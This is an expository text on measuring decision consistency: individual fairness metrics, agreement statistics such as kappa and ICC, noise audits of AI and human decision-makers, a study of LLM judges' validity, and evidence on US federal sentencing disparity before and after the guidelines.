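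Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed the best-known version, which researchers call individual fairness. One of their examples was a credit card company that used tracking data to decide which cards to show visitors to its website. They describe a decision system as something that assigns each person a probability of each outcome. The function that assigns distances between people is called a metric. Their condition is that for any two people x and y,

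D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here M(x) is the set of outcome probabilities for person x, D is the difference between two such sets, and d(x, y) is the distance between people x and y, from 0 to 1. If the only outcomes are acceptance and refusal, the simplest version of D is the difference between the two acceptance probabilities. Suppose two claimants are 0.1 apart and the system accepts one's claim with a probability of 70%. It must then accept the other's with a probability between 60% and 80%. Mathematicians call this requirement a Lipschitz condition.

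A system that refuses everyone satisfies the condition, as does one that accepts each person with a probability of 50%. Dwork and colleagues therefore add a loss function, which assigns a loss to each outcome for each person, and look for the probabilities with the lowest average loss that still satisfy the condition. A computer can find these probabilities efficiently. In terms of Hart's two-part maxim, the distances make the system treat like cases alike, but only the loss function can lead it to treat different cases differently.

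### Who sets the distances

Whether like cases are treated alike now depends on the metric, which would ideally reflect which people are truly alike for the decision at hand. Dwork and colleagues accept that in practice it will only be society's best approximation, and they say that justifying the assumption that a metric is available is among the most challenging parts of their framework. They distrust the company making the decisions, so they expect someone else will typically set the metric. A regulator might impose one, or a civil rights organisation might propose one. The metric should be public and open to debate and revision.

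They point out that organisations already use metrics without calling them that. Lenders compare applicants by credit score, and some colleges combine test scores with grades. Publishing these metrics would at least let people argue about them. But a credit score is a single number that ranks people from worse to better, so it gives little guidance on how alike two late claims are if one claimant was misled and the other was ill.

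Dwork and colleagues also consider asking a panel of experts for the distances. This takes a lot of work, because 1,000 claims make 499,500 pairs. They ask but don't answer how many pairs the experts would need to judge for a computer to reconstruct the rest to within a given error.

*Fairness Through Awareness* did not supply a metric, and for years nobody else produced one that was widely accepted. According to *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020), this led practitioners to dismiss individual fairness as impractical. The paper proposes learning the metric from data, which could be human feedback, hand-picked groups of similar examples, or invented examples that should get the same treatment as real ones. The benefit office could show its officials pairs of old claims, ask which pairs differ only in irrelevant ways, and fit a metric that puts those pairs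 close together.

The 2020 paper aims to put what people already agree on into the metric. This is sensible, but it limits what the method can do in ambiguous domains. Officials will probably agree that two claims are alike if they differ only in the claimant's surname. But they disagree about whether an earlier warning makes Claim 2 different from the precedent, and a metric that averages their answers will give a number without resolving the disagreement.

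### Likeness from text

Having a language model measure how similar two case descriptions are takes less work. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists as vectors and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Systems that show a language model similar past cases before it decides can use this method to find them.

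Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Metric-Fair Prompting*, applied the idea to 1,273 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam benchmark. They paired each question with the one whose text was most similar and gave both to the model Qwen3-14B at once. They prompted the model to identify the decisive clinical features, score each answer option, and give similar options similar scores. If a question appeared in two pairs and got two different answers, they prompted the model again to review it. Accuracy rose to 84%, from 68% when the model was given one question at a time.

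The improvement is large, but its cause is hard to tell. The new prompt asked for more careful analysis, the model saw two questions at once, and some questions got a second look. Any of these could have helped without the fairness condition. The condition was only an instruction in the prompt, and nothing checked that the model followed it. Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy, not how often similar questions got matching answers. They say the results are not always stable and that future work should learn the metric with clinical supervision.

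The paper's own examples show why supervision is needed. The most similar pair, with a similarity of 0.96, describes two women with liver damage after an operation. The correct answer to both is a harmful effect of the anaesthetic. The paper says the women differ only in age, but one had her operation five days earlier in Haiti and the other two weeks earlier in Guatemala. Those differences don't change the answer here, but the time since an operation or the country where it took place could change it in another case.

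The next pair scores 0.90. Both questions quote the same summary of a drug study, but one asks why a measurement is less precise in one group of patients and the other asks which statistical test to use. A third pair scores only 0.83, although it describes two drivers diagnosed with a bruised heart after car crashes. So the text measure scores two questions that need different answers as more alike than two patients with the same injury.

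Late claims could easily cause the same problem. "I had been warned about the deadline" and "I had not been warned about the deadline" differ by one word, but that word determines whether an important factor is present. Two claimants with identical circumstances may also describe them very differently, especially if one is writing in a second language. An office that compared claims by text similarity would need people to check that the claims it treats as close have the same relevant facts.

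### What happens near the boundary

Even a perfect metric can't remove the problem of claims that differ by a single day. Suppose the office receives 101 claims that differ only in how late they are, one for each delay from 10 to 110 days. Everyone agrees that it should accept the claim that is 10 days late and refuse the one that is 110 days late. Suppose also that each extra day between two claims adds 0.02 to the distance between them, up to the maximum of 1.

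If the system always gives the same answer to the same claim, every acceptance probability is either 0 or 1, and somewhere on the line an accepted claim must be next to a refused one. Their probabilities differ by 1, but the claims are only 0.02 apart, so the system breaks Dwork and colleagues' condition. Moving the cut-off only changes which two claimants are on either side of it.

To satisfy the condition, the acceptance probability may fall by at most 2 percentage points per day of lateness, so getting from 100% to 0% takes at least 50 days. The office could accept every claim up to 35 days late, refuse every claim 85 or more days late, and lower the probability by 2 points a day in between. A claim 60 days late would then have a 50% chance of acceptance. At least 49 of the 101 claims must have a random outcome, however the office arranges the decline.

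The same argument works for any chain of cases that starts with a certain acceptance and ends with a certain refusal. The probability of acceptance must fall from 1 to 0 along the chain, and it can't fall between two neighbouring cases by more than the distance between them, so the distances must add up to at least 1. If each step has length ε, the chain needs at least 1/ε steps. If the office had set the distance at 0.005 per day, the probability could fall by only 0.5 over the whole line, and no system could satisfy the condition while being certain to accept the first claim and refuse the last. The office would have to change its metric or give up one of its clear cases.

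Dwork and colleagues also offer a second way to measure the difference between outcomes, based on the ratio of their probabilities, which they think may be better in some respects. It makes this problem worse. The ratio between a 2% chance of refusal and no chance is infinite, so no finite distance between two claims allows it. If the system was certain to accept one claim, it would have to be certain to accept every other claim too. So if it might refuse any claim, it would also have to have some chance of refusing someone who was one day late after a month in a coma.

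A system that satisfies the condition will therefore have poor repeat consistency near the boundary. If two claimants are both 60 days late, each has a 50% chance, and half the time one will succeed while the other fails. Neither this nor DeepSeek's three approvals and three refusals of the same hot-water request breaks the condition, which limits differences in people's chances, not in their outcomes. The office could draw once for each claim and store the result, so that re-running a claim always gives the same answer. But two claimants who compare their letters could still find that only one succeeded, which would satisfy them only if they accept a lottery as a fair way to decide such claims.

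The reason model avoids randomness because it allows a single factor to change the outcome. If the office defines a "long delay" as more than 90 days, a claim that is 91 days late has a factor against it that a 90-day claim lacks, so the office may refuse the first and accept the second. The definition of the factor now causes the sudden change in outcome. A fixed cut-off gives two people with the same delay the same outcome, but it treats people one day apart completely differently. Randomising avoids this by giving people one day apart almost the same chance, though two people with the same delay may then get opposite results.

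## Measuring agreement between decisions

Once the office has settled which claims are alike, it can count how often they get the same outcome. The simplest test is to decide the same claims twice. Suppose the office runs 100 late claims through its AI system on Monday and again on Tuesday, with these results.

| | Accepted on Tuesday | Refused on Tuesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted on Monday | 40 | 15 | 55 |
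| Refused on Monday | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The decisions match on 70 claims, so the raw agreement is 0.70. This means that 30 claimants in 100 would have got a different answer on the other day. But even a system that ignored the files would sometimes make the same decision twice. If it accepted a random 55% of claims each day, it would accept the same claim twice with a probability of 0.55 × 0.55 and refuse it twice with a probability of 0.45 × 0.45. These add up to 0.505, so about half the claims would match by chance.

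The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to allow for this. *Beyond kappa* gives the definition in terms of the observed agreement, p_o, and the agreement expected if the two sets of decisions were unrelated, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

For the late claims, κ = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.39, so the system's agreement was 39% of the way from chance to perfect. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a negative kappa means it is worse. The same calculation works for two officials, or for an official and a model.

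### When agreement rises and kappa falls

Now suppose the system accepts nearly every claim. It accepts 88 claims on both days, refuses 2 on both days, and changes its answer on 10, five in each direction. Raw agreement rises to 0.90. But because the system accepts 93% of claims each day, chance agreement is 0.93² + 0.07² = 0.87, and kappa falls to 0.23. Kappa is low because raw agreement exceeds chance agreement by only 3 percentage points out of a possible 13.

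Statisticians call this the prevalence effect. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) traces it to samples in which one outcome is very common, or to a rater who strongly favours one outcome. If the system had also accepted the last two claims on both days, raw agreement would still be 0.90 but kappa would be −0.05. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes another example with high agreement and a negative kappa.

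Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault in kappa. Gwet, in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, counts it among kappa's "many well-documented deficiencies", because kappa can be unduly low when raters agree almost perfectly. A good argument for this view is that the chance figure of 0.87 is calculated as if the system guessed on every claim, but if most of the 88 claimants plainly deserved acceptance, agreeing about them wasn't luck. Gwet's alternative, AC1, keeps kappa's formula but sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average acceptance rate. AC1 is 0.41 for the first set of claims and 0.89 for the second.

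On the other hand, the low kappa reflects inconsistent refusals that are not apparent from AC1. Of the seven claimants the system refused on Monday, it accepted five on Tuesday. A refusal from this system therefore means very little, and the people it refuses are the most likely to complain.

No single number can show both facts, so an office should publish all four counts. It can also report agreement separately for each outcome, calculated as twice the number of claims that got that outcome on both days, divided by the total number of times the outcome occurred across the two days. For the second set of claims, agreement is 176/186 = 0.95 on acceptances and 4/14 = 0.29 on refusals.

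Lopsided samples are common in work on AI. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examines a benchmark in which language models judge whether chatbots' replies are safe, and 94% of the ratings are "safe". Two judges who each labeled a random 94% of replies "safe" would agree on 89% of them.

### Other kinds of decision

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. That is a poor fit if the office can refuse a claim, pay half or pay in full, since "half" and "full" are closer than "refuse" and "full". Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, added partial credit. Weighted kappa gives each kind of disagreement a weight and compares the observed total with the total expected by chance:

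κ_w = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (expected weighted disagreement)

Suppose two officials decide the same 100 claims, and each refuses 30, pays half on 40 and pays 30 in full. They agree on 60 claims, are one step apart on 32 and two steps apart on 8. By chance, they would be one step apart on 48 and two steps apart on 18. If one step counts as half a disagreement and two steps as a full one, weighted kappa is κ_w = 1 − (0.16 + 0.08) / (0.24 + 0.18) = 0.43. Ordinary kappa is 0.39, and counting one step as a quarter of a disagreement would raise weighted kappa to 0.47. Because the weights affect the result, the office should choose them before it sees the decisions. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, used simulations to show that weighted kappa suits ordered ratings. They found that it needs between 20 and 100 cases, depending on the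 number of grades in the scale, rather than the 200 estimated earlier.

Fleiss's kappa handles more than two decisions per claim. It uses the same formula as ordinary kappa, with p_o as the share of pairs of raters who agree, averaged over the claims. If five officials split 4–1, six of their ten pairs agree, a share of 0.6. A 3–2 split gives 0.4. Suppose the five officials decide ten claims. They unanimously accept four and unanimously refuse three, split 4–1 for acceptance on two, and split 3–2 for refusal on the last. Then p_o = (7 × 1 + 2 × 0.6 + 0.4) / 10 = 0.86. Of the 50 votes, 30 are for acceptance, so p_e = 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 and kappa is 0.71.

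Krippendorff's alpha can be used even when each official has read only some of the files, and it works for categories, ordered grades and numbers. It equals 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement between decisions drawn at random from the pool. In the Monday and Tuesday table, D_o is 0.30. The pool has 110 acceptances and 90 refusals, so D_e = 2 × 110 × 90 / (200 × 199) = 0.497, and alpha is 0.40. With complete data and two outcomes, alpha is almost the same as kappa and has the same problem with lopsided samples.

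For numerical scores, such as a rating of each excuse from 0 to 100, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from real differences between cases:

ICC = case variance / (case variance + rater variance + leftover variance)

If these variances are 60, 15 and 25, the ICC for a single rater is 0.60. If the office averages four raters, the last two terms shrink to a quarter, and the ICC becomes 60 / (60 + 10) = 0.86. Readers need to know which figure a report gives, because only the 0.60 applies to an office that relies on one official per claim. An ordinary correlation would be misleading here, because two officials' scores would correlate perfectly even if one always gave 20 points less than the other.

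All these statistics summarise a set of cases. To find out which claims are contentious, we can use the entropy of a panel's votes on each one:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of votes for each outcome. A unanimous panel has an entropy of 0, a 4–1 split has 0.72, and an even split, like DeepSeek's three approvals and three refusals of the hot-water request, has 1. An office could sort its claims by entropy and have someone read the files with the highest values. Entropy has no correction for chance, and it depends on who is on the panel, since five copies of one model may all agree on a claim that would divide five officials.

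### What counts as good agreement

Reports often describe kappa values in words. By custom, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". The statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed these labels in 1977 and admitted that the divisions were arbitrary.

The label "substantial" agreement can cover very different situations. At a 55% acceptance rate, a kappa of 0.61 means that the system agrees with itself on 81% of claims, so 19 people in 100 would get a different answer on another day. At a 93% acceptance rate, the same kappa means that about 5 in 100 would. The label doesn't show whether either rate is tolerable, which depends on what the claimants lose and whether they can appeal.

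The labels also suggest more precision than most samples allow. With 100 claims, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.57 for the first kappa, 0.39, and from −0.09 to 0.56 for the second, 0.23. The second interval covers every label from "worse than chance" to "moderate".

### Bias and noise

An agreement statistic shows how much decisions differ but not in what way. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, offer a way to find out. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist, had studied bias all his life. In an interview, Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, he recalls being struck by how much insurance underwriters varied when they judged exactly the same thing, and by how little anyone knew about it. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book to radiotherapy, sets out its two equations:

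mean squared error = bias² + noise²

noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise is the difference between decision-makers' averages, as when one judge is harsher overall than another. Pattern noise is variation in how decision-makers respond to particular cases. For example, a judge who is generally lenient may be hard on burglars. Occasion noise is variation in one person's decisions from one time to the next. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

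Suppose the office also decides how many weeks of back payments a late claimant gets. Officials X and Y each read two files twice, some weeks apart. For the example, suppose we know the right awards.

| | Claim A, first reading | Claim A, second reading | Claim B, first reading | Claim B, second reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official X | 24 | 22 | 8 | 10 | 16 |
| Official Y | 12 | 14 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
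| Right award | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

The average award is 13 weeks and should be 15, so the bias is −2 and its square is 4. If we square all eight errors and average them, we get a mean squared error of 18. That leaves 14 for noise, which we can check by averaging the squared distances between each award and the mean award for its own claim. (The first equation works with a single bias here because the office is two weeks too low on both claims. If the shortfall varied, we would square it for each claim and then average.)

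The 14 has three parts. X's average is 3 weeks above the overall average and Y's is 3 below, so level noise contributes 3² = 9. Based on that difference alone, X would average 21 weeks on claim A and 11 on claim B, but X averages 23 and 9. Y is also 2 weeks off on each claim, in the opposite directions, so these stable patterns contribute 2² = 4. Each reading is 1 week from that official's average for the claim, so occasion noise contributes 1. The book counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise, so its second equation would be 14 = 9 + 5.

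This split helps the office decide what to do. If the same officials read every file many times and the office averaged the results, that would remove the 1 but leave the 9 and the 4. Agreeing on a common scale of awards would reduce disagreement far more.

Reducing noise doesn't always reduce error, though. For example, a system might accept a claim only 30% of the time when it should always accept it. If an acceptance counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the expected squared error is 0.7, of which 0.49 is bias and 0.21 is noise. If the office made the system always give its most frequent answer, a refusal, the noise would vanish but the error would rise to 1. Under the equation, reducing noise is guaranteed to reduce error only when the bias stays the same.

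We can calculate the noise without the last row of the table, and the blogger Jason Collins points out that this avoids many debates about whether decisions are biased. He adds that two inconsistent decisions can't both be right. That is true of an insurance premium with one correct price, but not of Marmor's robbers, whose sentences of 10 and 12 years were both within the fair range. In an ambiguous domain, we can still measure the scatter, but we need a separate argument that it is unwanted before we can call it noise.

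Messing splits up the variation in AI ratings in much the same way. Differences between model judges' averages correspond to level noise, differences in how judges treat particular items to pattern noise, and differences between reruns to occasion noise. Prompt wording is a further source, with no exact counterpart in the book. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, also includes change over time. A model that shifts gradually will look noisy in pooled data, but the change is systematic and averaging won't remove it. Reruns may be the smallest source of variation. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), they accounted for about 1% of the variance in results on reasoning tasks.

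### Running a noise audit

In a 2016 article also called *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues describe a financial firm whose customer accidentally sent the same application to two of its offices. The employees were supposed to follow the same guidelines, but their quotes were very different, and the customer went to a competitor. A noise audit deliberately repeats this duplication with many files and many decision-makers.

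Their article measures the result with an index, which Collins explains. For two decisions, the index is their difference divided by their average. Prices of $200 and $400 differ by $200 and average $300, so their index is about 67%. The index for a case is the average over all pairs of decision-makers. On their first readings, the index for officials X and Y is 67% on claim A and 0% on claim B.

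Before collecting data, the office should write down which decision it is auditing and how much disagreement it would accept. The first question in Process Street's *Noise audit workflow template*, which draws on the book, is how people will react if the results show a lot of noise. This is sensible because managers who dislike the results can say afterwards that the test cases were unrealistic. For an AI system, the office should also record the model version, prompt and settings, which should be the same as those used for real claimants.

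The office then needs cases to test. People in an audit may remember a file they have seen before, but a model that starts afresh each time won't, so the office can test it on exact copies. Copies only test whether the model decides the same case the same way each time, so the office also needs other kinds of pairs.

| Pair | What differs | Example from the late claims | Outcomes should |
|---|---|---|---|
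| Copy | nothing | the same file, run again | match |
| Rewording | the language | "I was in hospital for 30 nights" becomes "I spent 30 nights in hospital" | match |
| Twin | people and events, but no relevant factor | a teacher with pneumonia and a driver with a broken hip, each in hospital for 30 nights and 100 days late | match |
| Contrast | a factor that should decide the claim | the same teacher, but with no hospital stay or other excuse | differ |

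The contrast pairs catch a system that simply accepts everyone.

At least two officials should separately confirm that the claims in each pair are alike in every relevant respect before anyone sees the system's answers. Officials who already know the answers may be tempted to find a relevant difference in every pair that the system treated inconsistently. If the officials disagree about a pair, the office can keep it but report it separately, since different outcomes might be justified.

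Messing requires reworded prompts to keep the task, content and answer format the same. In a test on multiple-choice questions, one version accidentally left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies were cut off, so Messing excluded that version. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of the variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%, making the models look far more sensitive to wording than they were.

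The mix of cases matters because of the prevalence effect. If the office accepts 93% of claims, a random sample of 100 will contain about seven refusals, too few to learn much from. The office should include extra refusals and close calls in the sample, report each group separately, and weight the groups by their real frequency for any overall figure.

An audit also needs enough runs to detect variation. If the system accepts a claim 90% of the time, there is a 59% chance that five runs will all accept it and the audit will wrongly list the claim as stable. With 20 runs, that chance falls to 12%. Messing recommends a small pilot that varies everything that varies in real use, followed by a larger study that concentrates on whatever caused the most variation. In the safety benchmark, using three judges and three prompts cut the standard error of the average score by 49%, at nine times the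 cost. Using all three judges, five prompts and eight reruns cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. But that score was averaged over 141 items, so the differences between reruns mostly cancelled out. They don't cancel out for a claimant who gets a single decision, so an audit of individual decisions shouldn't cut back on reruns as much.

Finally, the office compares the match rates. Suppose the outcomes match for 95% of copies, 93% of rewordings and 80% of twins. Then randomness and wording are minor problems, but something in the claimants' stories is affecting the decisions. The system may be reacting to facts that shouldn't count, such as the claimant's job, or the officials may have left a relevant factor off their list. Someone has to read the mismatched twins to find out which. The office should keep the cases and run them again whenever the model or prompt changes.

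### Reliable but not valid

A system could do well in every part of this audit and still apply the wrong standard. Researchers distinguish reliability, or how consistently a measure gives the same result, from validity, or whether it captures what it is meant to. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) show in *Toward Cultural Alignment* how much the two can differ.

Researchers had seven models write short illustrated stories about people managing diabetes in everyday life, set in five African communities: Hausa, Kikuyu, Luo, AmaXhosa and Xichangana. Nineteen people from those communities read the 199 stories. They highlighted passages that felt true or false to their culture, sorted them into categories such as food or forms of address, and scored each story from 0 to 100. Some errors were obvious to them, as when a story presented *umxhentso*, a traditional Xhosa dance, as a food. Five newer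 models then judged the same stories three times each, using the same scoring guide.

The researchers compared highlighted passages using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. If two readers each highlight ten passages and four of them match, F1 is 0.4.

| Comparison | Passages (F1) | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge with itself, across runs | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Human readers with each other | 0.42 | 0.67 |
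| Model judge with human readers | 0.09 | 0.46 |

The model judge was much more consistent than the people were, but it consistently highlighted different things. The agreement figure of 0.09 exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it requires identical words and the same category, and the judge tended to highlight whole sentences where people marked a short phrase. When Ochieng and colleagues accepted passages that shared more than half of the shorter one's words, the figure rose to 0.22. On category, where the start and end of a passage don't matter, the judge still agreed with itself about twice as well as with the readers, although the two figures are calculated slightly differently.

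The Xichangana readers gave their stories an average overall score of 24.5, while the five judges' averages were 36 to 45 points higher. Rerunning the judges would not have exposed this gap, because it is bias rather than noise. For the Luo stories, the judges' scores correlated strongly with the readers' (0.82 to 0.89), and their averages were within about 6 points of the readers'. A judge that is valid for one group of cases may not be valid for another, so each group has to be checked separately.

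The Xichangana readers also had the lowest intraclass correlation of any group, 0.33 for a single reader, even though they broadly agreed that the stories were poor. Their scores were so close together that small differences of opinion made up most of the variance and lowered the correlation. For numerical scores, this is the equivalent of the prevalence effect.

Ochieng and colleagues could test validity because they wanted to know whether stories seem authentic to a community, and its members are the natural authority on that, even if two to six readers can't speak for all of them. Nobody has the same authority over what counts as good cause for a late claim. The office can still check its system against claims whose facts have been altered to make the right decision clear, and against decisions that claimants have won on appeal. The altered claims cover only easy cases. The appeals include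 harder ones, but only those that somebody chose to appeal, and the appeal judges may be inconsistent too.

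## How consistent judges and doctors are, and what guidelines changed

Before calling an AI system unreliable because it changes its answer on 30 late claims in 100, the office should compare it with the people who would otherwise decide those claims. Researchers have studied human consistency closely in criminal sentencing and medicine, and both fields have tried to improve it with guidelines.

### Fifty judges, the same files

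In 1974, fifty federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont carried out what we would now call a noise audit on themselves (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974, *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*). Over six weeks, most of the judges received by post about thirty presentence reports, which are the files that probation officers prepare on convicted defendants. Twenty of the reports came from real cases typical of the judges' work, with names and dates changed. The judges wrote back with the sentences they would impose. These are the results for four of the twenty.

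| Offence | Most severe sentence | Median | Least severe sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 20 years and a $65,000 fine | 10 years and a $50,000 fine | 3 years |
| Bank robbery | 18 years and a $5,000 fine | 10 years | 5 years |
| Theft from interstate commerce | 7½ years | 3 years | 4 years' probation |
| Illegal entry | 3 years | 3 months, then probation | suspended if the defendant left the country |

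A few eccentric judges can't account for this. In the extortion case, twelve judges imposed 15 years or more and twelve imposed 8 years or less. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether to send the defendant to prison. Even without the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each case, the remaining judges disagreed about prison in 12 cases.

No one served these sentences, so the judges may have thought about them less carefully than usual. Partridge and Eldridge separately analysed eight familiar kinds of offence, using only judges with at least five years' experience, and found much the same spread of sentences.

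Parole is a bigger problem for the study. At the time, a parole board could free prisoners long before their sentences ended. With extortion sentences ranging from 3 to 20 years, the defendant could first ask for parole after as little as one year or as much as six years and eight months. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, cite a later reanalysis that attributed much of the apparent difference to judges' assumptions about how long the defendant would actually serve. Those assumptions may explain part of the gap between 3 and 20 years, but not why some judges chose prison and others probation.

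Partridge and Eldridge found that almost all the judges were relatively severe in some cases and relatively lenient in others, though a few were consistently harsher than their colleagues. In the terms of *Noise*, there was more pattern noise than level noise. Long-serving judges disagreed with each other as much as newer ones did. In one district, judges had to discuss each sentence with two colleagues before imposing it. After at least two years of these discussions, they still had no common approach when they worked through the experiment's case files alone.

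### Why the judges disagreed

A larger study, *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), helps to explain the pattern. Interviewers visited 264 federal judges across the country and asked each to sentence the offenders in sixteen invented cases. Each case had only seven facts, such as the offence, the offender's record and the amount of money involved.

The researchers then divided up the variance in prison terms, using the answers of 208 judges. The facts of the case accounted for 45% of it, and the judge's general harshness or leniency for 21%. Most of the remaining 34%, about 23 percentage points, came from judges giving the same fact different weights. For example, some thought bank robbery much worse than fraud, and others saw less difference between them. Together, general harshness or leniency and these disagreements about single facts accounted for about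 as much of the variance as the facts of the case. For fines, the facts explained 4% of the variance and the judge's general tendency explained 38%.

The interviewers also asked the judges what each sentence was meant to achieve. One invented case was a fraud of less than $1,000 by a young offender with a long record. Of the 56 judges asked about it, 24% wanted to deter the offender from doing it again, 20% wanted to deter other people, 20% hoped to rehabilitate the offender, 20% wanted to keep the offender off the streets, and 16% thought the offender deserved punishment. Judges who wanted to keep an offender off the streets tended to give longer prison terms than those who hoped for rehabilitation. The judges named their purposes after choosing the sentence, so some may have been rationalising. But if their answers were sincere, reading the files more carefully would not have made them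 agree, because they were applying different standards.

Clancy and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as estimates for real courts, where judges know far more than seven facts about a case. The cases also used extreme values, such as no record or a dozen arrests, which probably made the facts look more influential than they would in an ordinary caseload.

### A table with 258 boxes

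Congress responded with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which set up a commission to write binding guidelines. They applied to crimes committed from November 1987.

The guidelines use a table with 43 rows for the seriousness of the offence and six columns for the offender's criminal record. For someone who robs a bank unarmed and pleads guilty early, robbery starts at level 20, robbing a bank adds 2, and accepting responsibility takes off 3, which makes 19. Level 19 gives a range of 30 to 37 months for people with little or no record, and 63 to 78 months for those with the longest records. The top of each range is about 25% above the bottom, and the judge chooses a sentence within the range.

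Under the original system, a judge could leave the range in two situations. One was when the prosecutor asked for a lower sentence because the defendant had helped to prosecute someone else, which happened in nearly 20% of cases by the mid-1990s. The other was when the case had some feature that the commission hadn't adequately considered. The commission expected judges to use this second exception rarely, but they used it in another 10% to 12% of cases.

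This system settles in advance much of what the judges had disagreed about. It sets how serious robbery is relative to fraud, and how much a criminal record counts, for every judge in the country. This is similar to Westen's advice to write the standard down, though the commission had to choose one weighting from the many that judges had been using.

### Disparity before and after

In 1991, the commission reported that sentences in similar cases had become more alike, but it had used the factors in its own guidelines to decide which cases were similar. Anderson and colleagues point out that a sentence could then count as unwarranted disparity only if it departed from the guidelines, so the study mainly confirmed that judges were following them.

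Anderson and colleagues did not have to decide which cases were alike, because many courthouses assign cases to judges at random. Over hundreds of cases, each judge should get a similar mix of offences and offenders, so a lasting difference in average sentences must come from the judges. They compared the same judges before and after the guidelines, and counted acquittals and dismissals as sentences of zero months. They also allowed for chance, because even two equally strict judges will have slightly different averages.

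The expected difference between two judges in the same courthouse fell from 17% of the average sentence in 1986–87 to 11% in 1988–93. In months, the drop was proportionally smaller, from 4.9 to 3.9, because sentences had become longer overall. In *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity*, Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999) also looked at judges' general tendency to be severe or lenient, and found a similar decline using different data.

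In 2005, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial. Judges must still calculate the range, but they no longer have to stay inside it, and two rulings in 2007 gave them still more freedom. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked over 600,000 defendants to their judges and again relied on random assignment. Drawing a judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a defendant's sentence before *Booker* and 5.3 months after the 2007 rulings.

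The United States Sentencing Commission (2019) later examined 30 cities. It calculated how far each judge's sentences were, on average, from the bottom of the guideline range, then measured the gap between the highest and lowest averages in each city. The gap widened in 25 of the 30 cities between the first and last periods, though more slowly after 2011. Law360 reported that it shrank in Oklahoma City.

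| Source | What it measured | Before the guidelines | While they were binding | After *Booker* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | expected gap between two judges' average sentences | 17% | 11% | |
| Hofer and colleagues | share of the variation in sentences due to the judge | 2.32% | 1.24% | |
| Yang | extra time from a judge one standard deviation harsher than average | | 2.6 months | 5.3 months |
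| United States Sentencing Commission | average gap between a city's highest and lowest judge, in percentage points | | | 18.2, then 23.7, then 27.6 |

The rows use different measures, so we can't compare the sizes of their figures. But disparity fell when the guidelines became binding and rose when they stopped being binding, which is good evidence that the guidelines caused the changes. However, Congress also passed many mandatory minimum sentences from the mid-1980s, which may explain part of the first decline.

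All these figures are much less dramatic than a range of 3 to 20 years for one defendant, partly because averages hide pattern noise. Suppose one judge gives every robber 8 years and every fraudster 2, and another gives all of them 5. If each sentences equal numbers of robbers and fraudsters, both will average 5 years and the comparison will show no disparity, although every defendant would have got a different sentence from the other judge. In the 1974 experiment, most disagreement was of this kind. The guidelines probably reduced it too, since they fixed the weights of the main facts, but we can't tell from these studies by how much.

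### Where the discretion went

A judge who must follow a table has less discretion, but someone still has to decide what the defendant is charged with and which facts go into the calculation. Anderson and colleagues give the example of two prosecutors who could charge the same person differently, one with a charge that carries a ten-year minimum and the other with a charge that leads to a five-year sentence. The two sides can also agree on facts as part of a plea bargain. Their study didn't measure either practice. *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (2013) notes that many other studies also miss these effects because they start from the recommended sentence, which is partly a product of charging and bargaining.

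Prosecutors seem to respond to what judges can do. In the published version of her paper, Yang (2014) finds that they don't apply mandatory minimums to all eligible cases uniformly, and that their choice appears to depend on who the judge is. A mandatory minimum binds the judge even when the guidelines don't. Yang (2015), in *Free at Last?*, reports that after *Booker*, prosecutors responded to judges' greater discretion by charging black defendants with binding minimums. The gap between black and white defendants' sentences widened by two months. This evidence shows that prosecutors can offset a judge's choices, but because it comes from the period after judges regained their discretion, it doesn't show how much discretion moved to prosecutors when the guidelines first took effect.

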